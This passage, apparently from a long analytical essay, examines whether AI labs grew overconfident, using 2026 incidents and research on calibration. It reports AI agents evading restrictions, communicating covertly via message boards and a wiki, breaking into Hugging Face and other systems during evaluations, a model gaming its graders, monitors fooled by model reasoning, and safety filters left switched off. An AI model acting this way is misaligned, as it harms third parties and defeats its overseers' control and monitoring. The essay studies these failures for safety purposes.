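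METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that AI models could automate research and speed up technical progress beyond what society can manage. Anthropic argued in February that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to show what the model couldn't do.

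Even if all 16 respondents had agreed, and were a random sample of the staff, up to 17 per cent of their colleagues could have disagreed. A larger survey would not fix the more serious problem that respondents were judging a new model after working with several weaker ones. If they reasoned as Moore and Healy's model predicts, they would have underestimated the new AI model's ability. In a February 2026 note on its scaling policy, Anthropic itself wrote that ruling out the relevant threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it had committed to writing sabotage reports rather than relying on those judgements alone.

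METR had a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive unpublished data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that Anthropic was slow to recognise how capable its models had become, as one would expect if experience with weaker models had led it to underestimate them. But METR said only that the crossing was plausible, and a single disagreement about an uncertain threshold can't establish a bias.

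Reviewers had less access to the part of the August report that contains the continuity argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Reviewers in this position can find gaps in an argument, but they would need logs, staff interviews or their own tests to check independently whether the record is as clean as the lab believes.

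The criticism from thezvi, who worked only from the public version, is broader. Thezvi welcomed the August report for revealing alarming things Anthropic could have kept quiet, and agreed that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations would probably have come to light. But thezvi doubted that Anthropic would notice as reliably as it assumed, because it had overlooked intrusions by its own models until it went back through its logs. The complaint most relevant to overconfidence is that Anthropic several times concedes an objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged.

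That complaint is partly unfair, since Anthropic did raise its rating to "low" because of its uncertainty, even though its individual claims implied "very low". But it identifies a dependence between claims that readers can check. If staff discover that models conceal things better than they had thought, they should become less confident in the record of earlier models and in every claim that depends on it. Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases built on having looked for problems and found none. Their objection is especially strong here, because the continuity argument uses the same failure to find problems as evidence about models that nobody has yet examined. A lab could make the dependence visible by stating how the overall risk would change if its main claim about concealment were wrong.

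## What the 2026 incidents show about the labs' earlier confidence

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its test records and found that its models had also entered other organisations' systems. Both labs have since published much of what their staff saw and did, so outsiders can compare the labs' earlier confidence with what happened.

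If success had made the labs overconfident, staff would tend to read an early warning as harmless and would stop investigating once they had a reassuring explanation. The labs would raise their risk ratings only long after the evidence had changed. Without that overconfidence, the first clear warning should have changed what the labs did.

This is only a rough test. Confusion or lack of time could lead to the same mistakes in a lab with no record of success, and we have no such lab for comparison. A warning that looks clear now may have looked like one of many at the time, so it matters who saw each warning, what else they knew and whether they had the power to act.

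### OpenAI's warnings

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many copies ran at once as agents, taking actions on a computer without a person directing each step. For many tasks, OpenAI had not allowed the agents to use the internet or contact each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for others in a shared software service on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

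The next warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using the service as a message board and moving through the network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had internet access and a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

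OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were responsible.

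OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day it wrote "should have", which admits fault more plainly. OpenAI did not claim in either statement that an earlier response would have prevented the breach, although The Next Web titled its article *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

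The late-May signs are weak evidence of overconfidence. The leaders who handled the July outage can't have dismissed the warning, because it never reached them. The officials who approved Challenger's last launch were also never given a warning that others had raised. The team that saw the late-May signs may have thought them harmless or may not have known whom to tell. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing how its procedures had shaped the response.

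The decision of 27 June fits overconfidence better, because OpenAI's staff had seen the warning and traced its cause. But they may have doubted they were allowed to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

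Suppose complacent staff would let an evaluation continue after such an alert 80 per cent of the time, and staff merely unsure of their authority would 60 per cent of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance of complacency at 57 per cent. To change that estimate much, we would need to know what the staff said to each other that day and how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

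The response on 5 July was quick, but it dealt with the damage without addressing why the agents had caused it. NASA had responded to falling foam in much the same way. OpenAI's security team seems to have treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, to be solved by fixing a vulnerability and replacing credentials. The team may have believed the models were well behaved, or may only have been following the habits of security work.

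### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had not noticed three incidents until it went looking. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began to review 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified the incidents, the earliest from April. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises, had left a connection open.

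Anthropic acted quickly on a competitor's mistake, much as the heart surgeons learned more from colleagues' failures than from their own. A thoroughly complacent lab would have assumed it could happen only at OpenAI. But the first incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them (Casar, 2026). He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. If somebody saw it and thought it harmless, that would be much better evidence of overconfidence than nobody having looked.

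The first search also missed an incident. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set of runs with internet access that the search had overlooked. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine. The model had repeatedly tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software kept it running, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

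Anthropic took a shortcut in its first search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it kept looking afterwards. That is hardly complacent, though one could say the first search stopped too soon, as the overconfidence explanation predicts.

The date of the fourth incident is more troubling. In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 probably had no dangerous goals, partly on the grounds that nobody had seen warning signs in earlier models. By then an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system, and nobody at the company knew. Anthropic has found no sign that the models in the four incidents had goals beyond the assigned task, so its narrow claim about coherent misaligned goals may still be true. But its argument from the lack of warning signs also assumes that people would notice serious misbehaviour, and they took about seven months to notice this break-in.

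### From an operational failure to misalignment

In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The models had repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation, so Anthropic concluded they had attacked real systems by mistake. It also drew "cautious optimism" from the newest of the three models, which had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

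By 31 August, Anthropic had added two alignment problems to its account. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, withdrew the July explanation. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", which favoured readings of the evidence that let them continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said.

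The new conclusion came from experiments in which staff reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the task history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident.

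The experiments also undercut the July optimism about the newest model. When staff reran its transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic had judged the model partly by one good outcome, much as Baron and Hershey's students trusted a classmate who had drawn a lucky card, although Anthropic had warned in July that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

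Later tests give some support to the hope that newer models would behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because, before acting, the newer models correctly stated that their environment was simulated.

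The July explanation was convenient for Anthropic because it put most of the blame on a faulty setup rather than on its models' training. But the company published it within a week of finding the incidents, arranged for outsiders to check it, and overturned it in six weeks. An overconfident lab could easily make the same mistake, but would be less likely to run the experiments that exposed it. A more lasting concern is that Anthropic's pre-release audits, which had been part of the reason for its confidence in earlier models, had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

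### The risk ratings

In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave much the same rating in February 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models", because Mythos Preview was more capable and worked more independently. In August it raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic attributed the August change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Anthropic had also asked a Claude model to check a draft of the report against internal messages and documents. The review, which Anthropic published, showed that senior people had argued on both sides of the decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its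 bioweapon filters off*.

The rating lagged only slightly behind what Anthropic knew. The company published its August report three weeks after finding the first incidents, and more than two weeks before announcing that they involved alignment problems. The rating lagged further behind the incidents themselves, since the first known intrusion was in January, but staff couldn't account for an intrusion they hadn't noticed.

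The series of increases might still mean that the earlier ratings were too low, or that the risk itself grew. If a forecaster keeps raising a forecast of the same risk, there is reason to suspect that they start too low, because a well-calibrated forecast already includes any increase that could be foreseen. But Anthropic was rating a new and stronger set of models each time, so every rating could have been right when staff wrote it.

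Anthropic has since revised one rating for the same period, on chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters meant to block dangerous biological help did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the failure triggered no alarms and left no ordinary record.

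When Anthropic found the gap, it had an AI model read everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They also concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than they had thought.

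In February, Anthropic had called this risk "very low". It now rates the February risk as "low", because the original report had not considered the contractors' platforms. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the change applies only to known types of weapon. The February rating is the clearest case of a published rating that was too favourable by the lab's own later standard. Anthropic could learn nothing about these platforms from eleven months without an alarm, because no alarm could have sounded.

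It is less clear that earlier success caused the omission. Staff may have left the platforms out because nothing had ever gone wrong there, or because nobody thought of them. If nobody thought of them, staff would have made the same mistake in the company's first month, before it had any successes.

### Signs of correction

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also delayed the release of Astra, its next major model, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Axios, August 2026). In September it shelved the planned October release of a version called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

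That decision is good evidence against continued overconfidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over a test result, not because the model had already done damage. But the decision came after the public failure in July, which might have corrected OpenAI's confidence much as further tosses corrected the early winners in Eben and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's decision in September therefore doesn't show how confident it was in May.

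Anthropic made some corrections before it knew of any incident, which its staff would not have done if they had thought that past success guaranteed safety. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview in February, after noticing that the model was learning to satisfy its graders without doing the tasks properly. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

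But the trouble was in evaluations, which Anthropic admits this work overlooked, especially those that contractors ran. A lab can be worried about risk in general and still be overconfident about one part of its operations, as NASA was.

Since the autumn, Anthropic's leaders have argued publicly for slowing down. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a first essay about pacing the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research.

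These steps may be sincere but have little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A lab could accept a delay that short even if its view of the risk had barely changed.

Many employees are more worried than their companies' actions suggest. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many staff no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

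This resembles the gap Feynman found between NASA's working engineers and its managers. If a run of good releases has made anyone at the labs overconfident, it may be the executives, who hear about problems secondhand. But worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and they could be overestimating the risk. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

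### Other explanations

Labs can make risky decisions without being overconfident. A lab that judges the danger correctly may still go ahead because it expects less careful competitors to do so anyway. We would expect such a lab to ask for limits that bind everyone. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of the whole industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised a proposal from the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits.

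A lab that thought its own models perfectly safe would have less reason to want such limits. It might still want them if it wrongly thought it was much safer than its rivals, an error called overplacement. So these public appeals support the competition explanation but don't rule out overconfidence.

Commercial pressure is even harder to separate from overconfidence. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Doing so while knowing the risk is a different mistake from coming to believe the risk is small, though the first can gradually turn into the second. Private documents would help tell them apart, because an executive who knew the risk would probably have written about it more frankly there than in public. Some of these documents may become public, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and 15 states have told the company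 to preserve its documents.

Weak detection explains much of the labs' earlier confidence. OpenAI had AI monitors reading the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the breach to improve these monitors, so this result probably makes them look better than they are. In September, OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been posting messages on a little-known German wiki, after outside researchers found about 18,000 of the messages.

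Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The first three incidents it found involved six of 141,006 runs. A random 1 per cent sample of these runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a random 10 per cent sample about a 47 per cent chance. Staff who judged sensibly from such samples could have become quite sure that nothing was wrong. More monitoring may not be enough. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and it raised no alarm.

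A lab decides where to put its monitors based partly on where it expects danger. Anthropic began running these cybersecurity exercises in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much weaker model than Mythos 5. It later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. One layer might have been enough for a model that couldn't break into much, since it would do little harm if it reached the internet by accident, but relying on one layer was dangerous with Mythos 5.

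In this case, Anthropic kept using a practice that had been adequate for weaker models but wasn't for stronger ones. To attribute this to earlier success, we would need evidence that staff considered a second layer and rejected it because earlier tests had gone well. They may simply have been busy. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and its evaluations may have been under similar strain.

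The contractor's error is the simplest explanation of the Anthropic incidents, but only a partial one. All four happened in exercises that Irregular had built, and Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The error explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed, or why the models carried on despite evidence that they had reached real systems. It also doesn't explain what happened at OpenAI, whose agents broke out of an environment that the company had tested.

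### Rehberger's argument

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger argued that companies increasingly let AI models take consequential actions, even though the models don't follow instructions reliably and attackers can mislead them. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies become less careful or drop human checks. They come to treat the absence of a successful attack as evidence of good security.

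Some of the 2026 incidents fit this well. Under OpenAI's rules, certain agents were not supposed to communicate or use the internet. Staff saw agents do both in May, traced the message board in June and let the evaluation continue. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

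Familiar names may also have made misbehaviour less alarming. Anthropic had described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in the documents it publishes with new models. For example, Claude Fable 5 had rationalised fixing prices in a business simulation, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic calls the 2026 incidents more severe cases of these known problems. That is probably accurate, but like NASA's "in family" label, it could make a serious problem seem less alarming.

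The argument fits less well in other respects. Normalization of deviance requires people to know about a departure from the rules and accept it, but the leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage did not know about the message board. Rehberger was also writing about products and outside attackers, while the 2026 incidents happened in tests that the labs ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when tested with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. So the labs had kept strong checks on their products but left them off during tests, where they expected less harm.

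Like the accident inquiries, Rehberger's examples don't show how common the pattern is. We would need to know how often companies tightened their checks after a small failure, as Anthropic did in February and April, and how often they relaxed them.

### Judging the ratings by what followed

Calling the "very low" ratings wrong because incidents followed may be outcome bias. The ratings concerned the risk of a catastrophe, and none of these incidents was one. A perfectly calibrated lab could have given the same ratings and had the same incidents.

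The incidents are still evidence, because they show how a catastrophe might begin. If each one had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming catastrophic, a year with five of them would carry a risk of about 0.5 per cent, which many people would not call very low. If the chance was one in 100,000, the risk would be about 0.005 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and thezvi doubts that Anthropic strictly defines "very low", "low" and "medium". Without strict definitions, no sequence of events could show that a rating was wrong.

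How the labs describe these near misses may affect what they learn from them. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", which draws attention to what almost happened. Anthropic's July post focused more on what had gone right, such as the model that stopped.

It is fairer to judge the labs' reasoning by what they knew or could easily have found out. In May 2026, before either lab had disclosed an incident, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of dangerously speeding up research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report, which also wrongly counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Later evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, so the conclusion may well have been right even though the argument for it was too weak.

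By the same test, Anthropic's February rating for biological misuse was poorly supported whether or not any contractor had misused the models, because staff had left out platforms with tens of thousands of users. The misalignment rating is harder to fault, because staff did not know about the January incident and had disclosed many limits of their monitoring. But even without an accident, they could have found out how many of their own cybersecurity tests nobody was watching.

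## Tests of ways to correct overconfidence

Warning people about a bias, or telling them to think harder, often does little to correct it. Psychologists have had more success by changing how people reach a judgement or what they learn afterwards. Nobody has tested these methods on an AI lab's risk estimates. Most of the evidence comes from students answering quiz questions, volunteers forecasting world events, and engineers reviewing plans.

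### Writing down reasons to doubt

In the best-known experiment, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (*Reasons for Confidence*, 1980) analysed the answers of 68 volunteers to general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rated each reason's strength.

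Without the reasons, they were 72.0 per cent confident on average and right 62.9 per cent of the time, making them overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the reasons, they were 69.7 per cent confident and right 66.9 per cent of the time, which cut the gap to 2.8 points. A little more than a third of this improvement came from lower confidence. The rest came from a rise in correct answers that was small enough to be due to chance.

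A second experiment with 200 people tested which reasons matter. Writing one reason in favour of the chosen answer hardly changed overconfidence, which went from 9.8 points to 9.4. Writing one reason against it reduced overconfidence from 7.4 points to 5.2. That drop could have been chance, but people's stated probabilities matched their results significantly better at each level of confidence.

People who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it did not clearly improve. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the reason against often only qualified the reason in favour. A risk report could have the same weakness if its authors write the limitations as qualifications of an argument they have already accepted. Anthropic's list of findings that would cast doubt on its Opus 4.6 report is closer to what worked, because each item is a way the conclusion itself could be wrong.

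Arguing against oneself is also hard. Of the 66 people asked only for reasons against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. A team can avoid this by giving the job to someone else. *Known Unknowns* (2015) lists appointing a "devil's advocate" among the techniques that have reduced overconfidence.

*Categorical Confidence* (1983) suggests that asking people why they might be wrong may reduce overconfidence only by hinting that they should lower their confidence, without improving their sense of how much they know. Lab staff who took the hint would raise their risk estimates for every model but be no better at telling which models were dangerous. That would help a lab that was overconfident about all its models, but it would make a well-calibrated lab's estimates less accurate.

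Asking people for reasons they might be wrong has also failed to correct overconfidence in professionals. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), some lawyers had to give reasons why they might not achieve the goals they had set for their own cases, but this did not improve their calibration. Lab staff judging a model they built are probably more like these lawyers than like students answering general-knowledge questions.

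### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly, and each member writes down why before anyone speaks. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in 2007, citing a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Klein overstated what the study found. People who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined it might happen. The researchers did not check whether the extra reasons were any good.

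Later experiments show fairly consistently that premortems lower confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a flu lockdown, and the premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a large effect, 0.81 standard deviations, when 53 students assessed a university's response to a security breach. Nobody carried out the plan in either study, so we can't tell whether the students were too confident at the start or became too doubtful.

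Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, based on a real project. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to find the risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges who did not know which method each team had used found that the premortem teams produced more risks that were both creative and plausible. Collins reports that these teams were also better at finding the rare, severe problems that people on the real project had missed. But 101 people make only about 20 teams, so the result should be replicated.

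Premortems can also lead people to blame failure on things outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, but they tended to blame the imagined failure on causes such as bad luck, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Lab staff might similarly imagine that a contractor's mistake or an unusually clever attacker caused a disaster, and overlook their own decisions.

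The labs already do something similar when they list the ways a model could cause great harm, but they could also use a premortem to examine the argument in their risk reports. Staff would imagine that the model had caused a catastrophe a year after release, and that investigators had found the error in the report. Each person would then write down which claim had been wrong. Had Anthropic's staff done this in early 2026, someone might have thought of a platform where the biological filters were off, or of test runs that nobody was watching. That is easy to say in hindsight, and a premortem would also have produced many worries that came to nothing.

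### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, one takes the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not), squares it, and adds up the squares. If a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance and it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.

If it doesn't happen, the score is

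(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) used this score in a two-year contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The most effective training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

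In the first year, untrained people working alone scored an average of 0.40 (lower is better) on forecasts made in the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. Trained people working alone scored 0.36, and trained people in teams scored 0.30. In the second year, the researchers put the top 2 per cent of forecasters into teams together, and they scored 0.19. They did not fall back towards the average, so their first-year success must have been partly skill. This is a good counterexample to the idea that success makes people worse judges, although these forecasters kept getting new scores on the same kind of question.

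Everyone in the tournament could see their scores, so we can't tell from it how much the scoring helped. A small study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested feedback more directly. People answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how well calibrated they had been. On questions about as hard as those in the Sabines experiment, 12 participants' overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0. Koriat and colleagues note that almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, but that it did not carry over to tasks with different content.

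Even years of feedback may leave some overconfidence. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 chess players who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. Their official ratings were based on their results, but they thought their true ability was 89 points higher. By the standard rating formula, that belief implies they would win about 63 per cent of the available points against equally rated opponents, when they should expect 50 per cent.

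Another problem with scoring forecasts is that it can reward overconfidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 per year. One forecaster gives that estimate, and another says one in 100,000. In a year without a catastrophe, the first scores 0.000002 and the second scores almost exactly zero, so the overconfident forecaster gets the better score. There is a 99.5 per cent chance that five years will pass without a catastrophe, leaving the overconfident forecaster with the better record. A lab that promoted people on such scores would favour those who underestimate the risk most.

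The honest forecaster has the better expected score, but only by about two millionths per year. Some scoring rules penalize extreme errors more heavily, but none can help much until a disaster has happened. A rating such as "very low" can't be scored because it isn't a number.

A lab could instead forecast smaller events that it can check within weeks. Before a release, staff might write down the probability that outside testers will break a particular safeguard within a month, or that monitors will miss more than a tenth of planted attacks. OpenAI's staff could predict the result of each small training run before using those runs to decide about a larger one.

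Suppose staff give a 10 per cent chance to each of 20 unwelcome events. If the staff are well calibrated, about two should happen. If six or more happen, something is probably wrong with the forecasts, because a calibrated forecaster would see that many only about once in 90 times, assuming the events are independent. If a single fault could cause several of them, even a calibrated forecaster would see such results more often, and the lab would need more forecasts, preferably about different models and safeguards.

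Good scores on small events would not prove that staff judge catastrophes well, since the benefit of feedback did not carry over to different content in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study. Bad scores would be more informative, because if staff are overconfident about safeguards they can test every month, we have little reason to trust their confidence about events they have never seen.

### Getting near misses reported

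People can correct their forecasts only with events that somebody notices and reports. The NASA participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment rated a lucky manager much like a successful one, so an organization might easily overlook its own near misses. In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions that make people more likely to recognize near misses.

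Researchers used a database of anomaly reports from uncrewed NASA missions. Staff reported more near misses when the organization had a stronger safety climate, meaning more emphasis on safety, and when the project's stakes were higher. The effect of each condition also depended on the other. Projects that differ in climate or stakes probably differ in other ways, and some may have had more near misses to report. The researchers therefore ran laboratory experiments, which confirmed that each condition made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success.

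This suggests a fairly easy remedy, since leaders can emphasize safety to their staff. It may also mean that a lab recognizes fewer near misses when it thinks little is at stake, as it might during tests.

A report must also reach someone who can act on it. At OpenAI, a team saw agents communicating in May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know about it. A lab could record who read each near-miss report and what they changed. It should also avoid rewarding teams for having few reports, because the easiest way to earn that reward is to stop reporting near misses.

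### When accountability helps

People often, but not always, think more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care more about accuracy and how people reached their judgement than about how things turned out.

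People tend to move towards their audience's view when they know what it is. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they tend to look for arguments to defend it, which can make them more confident. A late review may therefore make a lab more confident in a judgement it has already made. If staff have drafted a risk report, the leadership wants to release the model and the reviewers arrive in the last week, the staff have a strong reason to defend the draft. It would be better to tell staff before testing begins that outsiders will examine their reasoning, and to judge them on the quality of that reasoning even if the release goes well.

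A safety case can make this kind of review easier by recording doubts openly. Some safety engineers list "defeaters" for each claim, facts that would make the claim false or break its link to the evidence. For example, a lab might claim that its monitors would catch a misbehaving model. One defeater is that some runs have no monitor. Another is that the model's written reasoning may mislead the monitor, as happened when Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The lab would then have to answer each defeater or leave it open where reviewers could see it.

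This resembles the full lists of reasons that reduced overconfidence in the Sabines experiment, but authors who expect the system to be safe could still write weak defeaters and answer them easily. We know little about how often reviewers would notice. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and was still badly flawed. METR's reviewers have found weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments, but nobody knows how many they missed. Researchers could find out how often reviewers miss flaws by planting some in otherwise sound safety cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. They could also tell half the reviewers that the system had a long record without failures, to see whether those reviewers catch fewer.

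### Assessors inside the labs

In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders a larger role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

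OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms meet several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The assessors are well informed, and they can examine how staff reach conclusions while the work is under way. They may also hear about a warning that never reached the leadership. METR's reviewers had much less access when they examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report.

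The arrangements also have weaknesses. An agreed scope can miss the part of the company where the trouble is, as the labs themselves did before the 2026 incidents. A delay in publishing matters most just before a release, because a warning published afterwards can't affect the decision. Assessors who spend months inside a lab may come to share its staff's outlook, particularly if they watch several releases go well.

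Nobody has yet measured whether these assessors make the labs better calibrated, and the arrangements are too new to have produced much evidence. Assessors and staff could start now by separately writing down probabilities for the same small events. If the assessors' forecasts were consistently more accurate, that would be evidence that staff were missing something. If staff forecasts improved over time, we would also want to compare them with staff forecasts at a lab without embedded assessors, since the staff might have improved anyway.

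### AI models as reviewers

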